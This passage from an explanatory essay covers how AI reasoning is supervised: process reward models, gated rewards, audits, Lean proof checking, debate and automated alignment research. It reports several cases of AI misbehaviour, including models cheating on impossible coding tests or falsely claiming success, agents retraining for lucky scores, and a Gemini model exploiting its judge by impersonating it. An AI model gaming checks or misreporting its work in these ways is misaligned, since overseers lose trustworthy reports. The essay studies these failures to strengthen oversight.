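To fix this, Zhang and colleagues labeled every solution twice, once with continuations and once with an AI judge, and kept it only if both methods put the first error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on that 40% found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on continuation labels alone. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM, built with the same filter, had an F1 of 73.5 and located the error in 56% of the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions with right answers.

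For sincere mistakes, though, the filter discards much of the best evidence. Suppose the AI judge makes the same mistake about Alice's and Bob's bags. It approves every step of the faulty solution, while the continuations show that something went wrong. Because the two disagree, the filter removes the solution from the training data. The PRM then doesn't learn from it whether the faulty step is right or wrong, and keeps judging the step as it did before.

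Most of the discarded 60% may well be noise from unlucky continuations. But the rest may include convincing wrong solutions like those Lightman's team sent to its labellers. A developer using the filter could send a sample of the discarded solutions to human specialists.

### Scoring the reasoning only when the result passes

Developers can also leave the judge's scores unchanged and limit when they count. *Posterior-GRPO* (2025) does this for models that write programs. The model writes its reasoning and then a program, and the training system runs the program on test cases. A reward model scores the reasoning, but the score counts only if the program passes.

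Let *o* be 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails, and let *j* be the judge's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. Adding the two gives *o* + *j*. Gating gives

$$o\,(1+j).$$

| Solution | Judge's score | Added reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, with a convincing argument | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Passes, with a clumsy argument | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Passes, with a clear argument | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

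When the reasoning score is added to the outcome reward, a failed solution that looks convincing still gets some reward. If every solution in a group fails, the most convincing one gets the most reward, and training encourages it. With a gate, which rewards reasoning only when the final answer is correct, the small model that got a perfect PRM score for one empty sentence would have received no reward, because it never gave an answer.

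*Posterior-GRPO* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed versions trained only on test results by 4.5%. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that a judge's scores can supplement test results without taking over the training, as they did in several of the experiments described earlier.

The gate stops a false belief from earning reward only when the belief leads to a failure that the check detects. If the belief passes the check, the judge can make things worse. For the 20-kilometre fence, the lenient maths checker accepted both 20,000 posts and the correct 20,001. Training on results alone would reward both answers equally. If the judge also leaves out the extra post at the end, it might score the reasoning behind 20,000 at 0.9 and the reasoning behind 20,001 at 0.3. The gated rewards would then be 1.9 and 1.3, so training would favour the wrong answer.

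Gating also helps little on very hard problems. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 85% of the time. All eight then earn zero, so the model learns nothing from the judge's scores, however good they are. When a solution to such a problem does pass, the judge's assessment of its reasoning is especially valuable, because most passes may be lucky, as an earlier calculation showed.

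PROF, short for "process consistency filter" and also from 2025, uses the judge's scores only to choose training examples. The model writes more solutions than it needs, and the filter keeps the correct ones whose steps have the highest average scores and the incorrect ones whose steps have the lowest. Training then rewards only the final answers. Its developers report that this gave over 4% higher accuracy than blending the two kinds of score into one reward, and that it also improved the reasoning.

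Under PROF, a model gains less by impressing the judge, because a wrong answer earns no reward however highly the judge rates its steps. But the filter drops wrong answers with highly rated steps, which is how a sincere mistake looks when the judge makes the same mistake. Training then has less opportunity to discourage it. As with Zhang's filter, the training data is cleaner, but results do less to correct the judge's blind spots.

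### Keeping results back to audit the judge

A developer can also train on judgement alone and use known results only to check how far the judgement can be trusted. The developer sets aside some problems with known results. The judge scores solutions to them without seeing those results, and the developer then looks for solutions that scored well but turned out badly.

An audit of this kind stays informative because nothing in training pushes the model towards mistakes the audit misses. In the earlier example, training cut a model's recurring mistakes from 100 to 20, and the judge then reported none. Suppose an audit detects half of all mistakes, whether or not the judge notices them. It would find 50 before training and 10 afterwards, and doubling these counts gives the correct totals. Further training raised the number of mistakes to 30 while the judge still reported none, but the audit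 would find 15.

The judge's scores also have to exclude the results, because including them brought back the gaming in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment.

A check can become less reliable even if its results never enter the reward, because developers act on them. Suppose a badly flawed model has a 10% chance of passing an audit by luck. If a developer runs the training ten times, changing something after each failure, and every run produces a badly flawed model, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. By keeping a model because it passed, the developer is optimising for the audit without trying to cheat.

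The same thing happens when developers choose between judges. Suppose 20 versions of a judge are all right 70% of the time, and the developer tests each on its own 100 cases. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will probably score around 79%. A developer who picks that version and reports its score would overstate its accuracy by about nine points. Testing it on new cases would give a score of about 70%.

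Best-of-*N* selection may already have become a less reliable test of process reward models (PRMs). Researchers had mostly relied on this test, which checks only final answers. It's a reasonable test, but Zhang and colleagues argue that developers had optimised their PRMs for it, and that the PRMs drifted towards judging final answers as a result. For four of the open PRMs they examined, more than 40% of the chosen solutions had their lowest step score on the last step, which usually contains the answer. Best-of-*N* scores couldn't reveal this drift, because a PRM that judges only final answers can still score very well.

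Tests of individual steps did reveal it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several tests that require a judge to find the first error in a solution. Most cover mathematics, but MR-Ben also includes medicine, biology, chemistry, physics, logic and programming. Another, PRMBench, uses a language model to insert errors into solutions and people to verify them, so it can test for particular kinds of error. These tests include only errors that someone has recognised, so they leave out any mistake that everybody shares. An audit by results can include such a mistake but won't show which step is wrong, so the two kinds of audit are most useful together.

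An audit needs enough cases to be informative. If none of 50 approved solutions turns out to be wrong, the true error rate among approved solutions could still be as high as about 6%. If the audit exposes a false belief, it is probably worth retraining the judge on the cases that exposed it. Those cases are then part of the training data, so the developer needs new ones to test the retrained judge.

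An audit can reveal a mistake, but the model trained on the judge's scores will keep making it until someone changes the judge, the model or the way people use them. In the heart-drug trial, patients benefited from the results only because the monitoring board acted on them.

### Proofs that a program checks

All of these designs depend on a fallible judge at some point. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean offer an alternative. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs. It is the most popular such language among mathematicians, largely because its library, Mathlib, contains so much verified mathematics.

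A small program at the centre of Lean, the kernel, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and what came before. Take the claim that the product of two odd numbers is odd. Write the numbers as 2*k* + 1 and 2*m* + 1. Then

$$(2k+1)(2m+1)=2(2km+k+m)+1,$$

which is odd. Suppose a model writes *k* − *m* instead of *k* + *m* on the right. The expression is still odd, so the conclusion is true and a hurried reader may not notice the slip. Lean rejects the proof, because the two sides are no longer equal.

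Formal proof checking is process supervision that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules, so making an argument more persuasive doesn't help it pass. A proof fails if any step doesn't follow, even if every mathematician believes it does or the final answer is right.

The guarantee depends on the kernel being correct, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels that can recheck a proof independently. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that any mathematics it accepts is consistent, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. A bug in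 the software that runs con-leche could still make it go wrong, so a translated version called con-ron runs on entirely different software. A bug would now have to affect all of these kernels in the same way to get a false proof past every check.

Some people worried that an AI agent might look for such a bug when it couldn't find a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an agent do this without being asked. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

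### What the program leaves unchecked

A kernel verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The real theorem says that, for positive whole numbers, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version looks the same at first glance but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

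That error is fairly harmless, because any attempt to prove a false statement will fail. A misstatement that makes the theorem weaker is more dangerous, because the weaker theorem may be easy to prove, and the kernel will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Checking a statement by eye can take a lot of work. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the Xena post appeared in November 2026, its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement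 is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense for a complete list, since a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false. A proof would be much weaker evidence if an error could make the statement easier to prove.

Outside mathematics, the premises are the main problem. Someone could enter the premises of the argument for encainide in Lean as assumptions and prove from them that the drug prevents deaths. The kernel would accept the proof, even though the sincere mistake would be among the assumptions, which Lean doesn't check. Formal proof could still have helped a little by forcing the author to list the assumptions, but no kernel can compare them with what happens to patients.

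### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release shows what a formal check adds and how easily people can overestimate it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) reports that the faulty argument was in a paper on abelian eightfolds, a kind of eight-dimensional geometric object. OpenAI also corrected 14 other manuscripts on 7 October.

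About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. OpenAI had warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). A faithful Lean version of the faulty argument would have failed the check. The sign error also spread as sincere mistakes tend to, because later work treated an earlier result as established and reasoned correctly from it.

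The withdrawals aren't strong evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. One error caused all three, so they count as a single event. If an error were equally likely to start in any of the manuscripts, there would be a 55% chance of it starting in one without Lean code. Understanding what the kernel does gives a better reason to trust a checked proof.

The code also has to prove the theorem in question. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper, which Xena calls impressive but not the main result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a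 manuscript "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

The formal and written proofs of a theorem sometimes differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Their paper, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), shows that the Lean code often needs stronger conditions than the text does. As Actu Alt Plus explains, one estimate in the text requires *m* + 4 derivatives of a function, while the code uses *m* + 5, so Lean proved a weaker version of the estimate than the text states. These differences don't cast doubt on what Lean did prove, but they mean that the check doesn't certify the written argument line by line.

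The three mathematicians also built a small example to show how much a Lean proof can differ from the written argument it is based on. They gave an AI model an argument containing a false factorisation and asked for a Lean version. The model corrected the factorisation without comment, and Lean accepted the result, although the written argument was still wrong.

Suppose that during training, a model writes its reasoning in ordinary language, a second model translates it into Lean, and the first model earns a reward if the translation passes Lean's check. If the second model silently repaired mistakes, the first would be rewarded for bad reasoning, much as it would be if it were graded against an answer key and reached the right answer by a wrong method. Having the first model write its proof directly in Lean avoids this problem.

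Size is another obstacle to checking a proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. When Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, tried to check it on his own computer, the machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

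### Training a checker of ordinary proofs

Most mathematical writing isn't in Lean, and much reasoning in other subjects can't be written in it. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) therefore trained a language model to check proofs written in ordinary language. Experts scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The model learned to list the problems in a proof and give it a score, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the experts'.

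A checker trained like this can give the right score for the wrong reasons. If a proof deserves 0, the checker gets full reward for saying so, even if it made up the flaw it describes. DeepSeek dealt with this by training another model to judge whether the problems the checker lists really exist and justify the score. With those judgments added to the reward, the average quality of the checker's reports, as rated by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores didn't change.

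DeepSeek then used the checker's scores to train a model that writes proofs. The model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for claiming that a faulty proof was complete. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students. Such results are no longer exceptional, but they show that a trained judge of reasoning can help a model improve a lot without a final answer to compare with.

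As the proofs became harder, DeepSeek relied less on experts. The system ran the checker many times on each new proof, used other runs to confirm any problem it reported, and took the outcome as a label. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Repeated checking works well for errors that the checker detects only some of the time, but it can't catch an error that the checker always accepts, and by that stage the labels included no independent source of truth that could have exposed one. Formalizing even a small sample of the proofs in Lean would have provided that source and allowed an audit of the checker.

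### The four designs compared

The table assumes that the known results are correct and that the formal proofs are written directly in Lean.

| Design | Shared false belief | Gaming | Right answer from bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels from results | Gets a bad label if it leads to wrong answers, though correct steps may get one too | A model can learn to exploit the PRM trained on the labels | Often gets a good label |
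| Reasoning scores that count only when the result passes | Earns nothing if the result fails, but the judge may favour it if the result passes | Persuasion alone earns nothing, but weak tests remain open to gaming | Earns less if the judge notices the flaw |
| Results kept back for an audit | Shows up in the audited cases, but someone has to act on it | Shows up as long as developers don't reuse the same cases to choose between models | Missed, unless someone also checks the steps |
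| Machine-checked proof | Fails if it concerns a step, but passes if it is in the statement or the assumptions | Requires a misleading statement or a bug in the kernel | Fails |

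## What can be done when the true result comes late or never?

Three of those four designs need known results, and the fourth needs a problem that can be expressed in formal logic. Many important questions meet neither condition. The heart-drug trial took about ten months to expose a mistake, but a government that reforms its pensions may wait forty years to learn whether the reform worked, and even then it will have no comparison group. The supervisor in the earlier example needed about 44 resolved cases to notice that failures had risen from 5% to 15%, and at one reform per decade, collecting that many would take more than four centuries.

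Judging whether a new AI system is safe is harder still, because waiting for the answer is dangerous. The trial's monitoring board could stop the drugs once the deaths had mounted up. Developers could similarly test a powerful system by giving it the means to do serious harm and watching what it does, but they might not be able to stop it afterwards.

### Safety research that nobody can check

One leading plan is to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on making their successors safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). In the plan they examine, agents and human researchers study the next, more capable agent and combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming.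 If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent, which then helps assess its successor.

Much of this work is fuzzy, meaning it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nearly everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though few could define what makes it one. Others are hard to supervise because people judge the results in systematically flawed ways. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, without good evidence that it existed.

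A safety assessment depends on judgements of this second kind. Researchers can't measure how a system will behave once it has real power, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in test conversations, and judge how well it predicts that behaviour. If their judgement is biased, training on it teaches the agents the same bias, and human reviewers will have trouble noticing the resulting errors. Training for approval also leaves in place the mistakes reviewers miss, like the 20 that survived in the earlier example.

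Agents may also make errors that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. The name is easy to fix once noticed, but reviewers seldom look for mistakes that people don't make. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow. Once agents design the measures as well, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that relies on it.

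Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models already make errors on hard work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These look like reward hacking and lying, so they are little evidence of how often agents are sincerely mistaken.

### When correct studies add up to a wrong conclusion

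A safety assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest an agent is safe but share an assumption about how models work.

Suppose developers start with a 20% probability that the agent is scheming. Each of ten studies comes out well 80% of the time if the agent is safe and 40% of the time if it is scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten come out well, that result is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely with a safe agent as with a scheming one, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

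Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that a scheming agent would then do as well in the studies as a safe one. The probability that a scheming agent does well in all ten is

$$0.9\times0.4^{10}+0.1\times0.8^{10}\approx0.011,$$

compared with 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 for a safe agent. The ten good results are now only about ten times as likely with a safe agent, so the probability of scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than before. A thousand more studies with the same assumption would hardly lower it.

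Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a similar overlap among AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. "Right" here means agreeing with most of 100 human annotators, so the measurement leaves out any error that most people share.

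Correlations between pairs also miss some kinds of dependence. For example, three studies might each have an even chance of being wrong, with the number of wrong studies always zero or two. Any two of them look independent, but if you know whether each of the first two is wrong, you know whether the third is.

In most sciences, people find errors like these when somebody builds on a false idea and it fails. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity led physicists to give up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment research can rely on this, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

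That argument is strongest for the first system able to do irreversible harm. Developers can learn a lot from the failures of weaker systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that the methods that catch it now will keep working on systems more capable than the people studying them.

### Which research can people evaluate?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement has improved, for example whether a model gives in less often to a user's false opinion. In normal science, they use experiments, predictions and mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue.

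The categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how much imagination it took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because it made predictions that people could test. He thinks humanity has a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science but a weak record of evaluating conceptual research.

A lot of alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith expects that developers can automate that part first. They could then use huge amounts of AI labour to find out which ways of supervising conceptual work succeed. At this stage, he asks only for research as good as that of top human experts, and he is cautiously optimistic that developers can reach that level without major conceptual advances.

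Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how cleanly the experimental part separates from the rest. He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues count that step among the most important tasks that people supervise badly. They add that even routine-looking experiments involve judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did.

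Carlsmith also recommends "process-focused evaluation", which means studying the system that produced a piece of work instead of the work itself. This is different from process supervision. People do it when they trust a textbook because of its authors' reputation and the peer review behind it. Developers who can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty could do it by training a model on the easier level and testing it on the harder one. A good result would be some evidence that the model can also handle a third level that they can't check.

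Tools that reveal what a model is trying to do would also help, but they would miss sincere mistakes. Most cardiologists in 1987 had excellent training and good intentions, so their mistaken advice on encainide would have passed an evaluation based only on those qualities.

### Training on failures that have a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) reports the most direct test of Carlsmith's hope so far. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, giving in to users' false opinions, and hiding uncertainty. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and saw the scores.

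A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and perfect performance. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which favours balanced improvement. Closing 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 50%, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives 30%.

For every failure, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. Agents that optimised for one benchmark didn't find a method that generalised, so using a variety of measures seems to matter.

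Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison is biased towards the automated methods, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and because the top score among roughly 150 automated methods is partly luck.

The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by retraining the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor found these cases, and none became a reported method. The models' scores for following instructions also fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check on general ability missed this because its samples were so small that it could only rule out drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

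These are impressive results for research where a score measures progress. They don't show that the same agents could judge whether a safety assessment is right. In the *TASTE* tests, even the best model agreed with experts on only 60% of pairs of research proposals. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise for when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The same problem arises when the failure is a false belief that the benchmark's makers hold. Some of the further tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to interview the models and judge their replies, and it may share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods.

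Bowkis and colleagues argue that, in general, developers can confirm that a skill has carried over to a harder task only if they can already evaluate that task. For example, developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model may become very good at predicting their results without learning what honesty looks like.

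### Breaking up the question

Supervisors can instead try to make the judgement easier by dividing a question into smaller ones or having two AI models debate it before a judge. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes the aim as reducing "harder problems to easier ones where human judgment can be relied upon".

In theory, a judge needs to check remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a debate about a long calculation. One debater, Alice, writes down every intermediate result. The other, Bob, points to a single step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge has to read at most

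$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits. A million steps require about 23 bits, mostly to find the place Bob has pointed to.

The proof relies on the judge getting that one step right. In 1987, Bob could have pointed to the claim that extra heartbeats help cause deaths, and a cardiologist acting as judge would probably have ruled for Alice.

Bob may also be unable to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses arguments in which one of many answers is wrong and neither debater could feasibly work out which. In its version of debate, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims instead of picking out the false one. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note that this works only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the final answer.

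*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes making debate more tolerant of a judge's errors by letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%. Alice then wins only if her argument holds up whichever 1% the judge gets wrong. The difficulty is choosing the set of questions to take the 1% from. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters who learn to win could steer most debates toward those questions.

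### What judges do with a debate

Experiments suggest that debate can correct some false beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people with no expertise in ten scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants' accuracy on a related question rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

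AI judges did less well. The researchers told some models to hold the false beliefs. Of these, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% correct before the debates to 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. A model told to believe something may not respond to evidence as it would if it had learned the belief in training.

Even the human result comes from a favourable case, because the questions had known answers and one debater always argued for the correct one. If both debaters share a false belief, assigning one to argue against it may still bring out missing evidence, but that debater has no correct account to offer instead.

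In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose solutions to programming and logic puzzles, a critic of the same strength agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. This suggests that a critic helps when it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

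Training also affects how well debate works, because both debaters learn what the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated it, and its accuracy declined after an early peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

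The researchers also had to limit the length of the critic's critiques, because it was winning almost every debate by writing long ones, which the judge favored. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In the main comparison between training with and without a critic, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers only for measurement. They say the most important open question is whether debate helps where no such answers exist.

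People don't always judge an AI's answers better when they have more time and sources. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 people assess GPT-4's answers to hard questions about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. After researching an answer online, participants were more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Half of them also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check the answers, but these questions produced no overall benefit.

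All these methods face a further problem in safety assessments. When the question is divided into parts, a judge must combine many probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current methods cannot do this well when the parts share assumptions, as the ten papers did.

Debate may be most useful for finding out what to test. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to reduce a dispute to a simpler point that a weaker judge can check. For the heart drugs, that point would have been whether suppressing the extra beats saves lives. No judge could have settled that by reading, but doctors would have known which trial to run.

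### Testing on a past the model hasn't seen

Supervisors can back-test a model by asking it about something that people found out after its training data ends, so the true result is already available. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory and seeing whether physicists from other fields can use an AI to reproduce them. The same approach works for forecasts. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend tests on completed research, though they don't report any results.

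A back-test can expose a mistaken belief that everyone shared at the time. If a model trained only on text from before 1987 were asked whether encainide would reduce deaths, it would probably say yes, and debaters and judges trained on the same text might well agree. The supervisor, who knows how the trial ended, would learn that a profession's mistake can pass through the model, the debaters and the judges uncorrected.

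The main constraint is time. If a model's training data ends in January, a test that December can cover forecasts up to eleven months ahead. Testing thirty-year forecasts would require a model trained only on text at least thirty years old. Carlsmith mentions separate training runs of this kind but notes that they would be much more expensive. Such a model would also have less training data, so its errors might differ from a current model's.

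The test questions may also be unrepresentative. People have already answered them, which suggests they were easier to settle than the questions still open. Nobody can back-test the first system more capable than its supervisors, because there is no past case to use. Published findings can also be wrong, and the test then penalises a model for disagreeing with them.

Carlsmith's other suggestions avoid some of these limits. Researchers could insert subtle errors into philosophical arguments and see whether people can find them with AI help, or build a simulated society and have models predict what happens in it. The researchers would know the right answers, but the tests would cover only errors they had thought of and a society they had designed.

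### What a clean audit proves

A supervisor who can't find out the truth about every case can sometimes afford to find it out for a few. Suppose the supervisor picks *n* cases at random, investigates each one thoroughly and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the audit leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

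$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If investigators check n cases and find no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean cases, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but a system that handles a million cases a year could still fail 10,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 investigations with no failures found.

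The investigators also have to recognise failures. If they detect only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*dn*). With *d* = 0.5, 300 clean cases leave failure rates up to 2% plausible. If the investigators share the system's false belief, *d* may be zero for the failures that belief causes, and then clean cases provide no evidence of how common those failures are, however many cases there are. When the true result isn't available, the best substitute may be a larger team with more expertise and time, which raises *d*, but not to 1.

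The limit applies only to cases like the ones sampled. A developer cannot infer from three hundred clean answers to ordinary office questions what the same system would do if it controlled a power station. Even within one kind of work, the cases may change once users learn what the system is good at.

An audit is therefore most useful where a few failures are tolerable. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if the system can do little harm before the next round of retraining. If one bad decision does at most ρ harm and the system makes *k* decisions between rounds, the total harm in that time is at most ρ*k*. In their example, a research agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends out a report, and then developers reset the data centre.

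Resetting it doesn't remove a sincere mistake from the report. If the report wrongly concludes that the next system is safe and developers act on that conclusion, ρ is no longer small.
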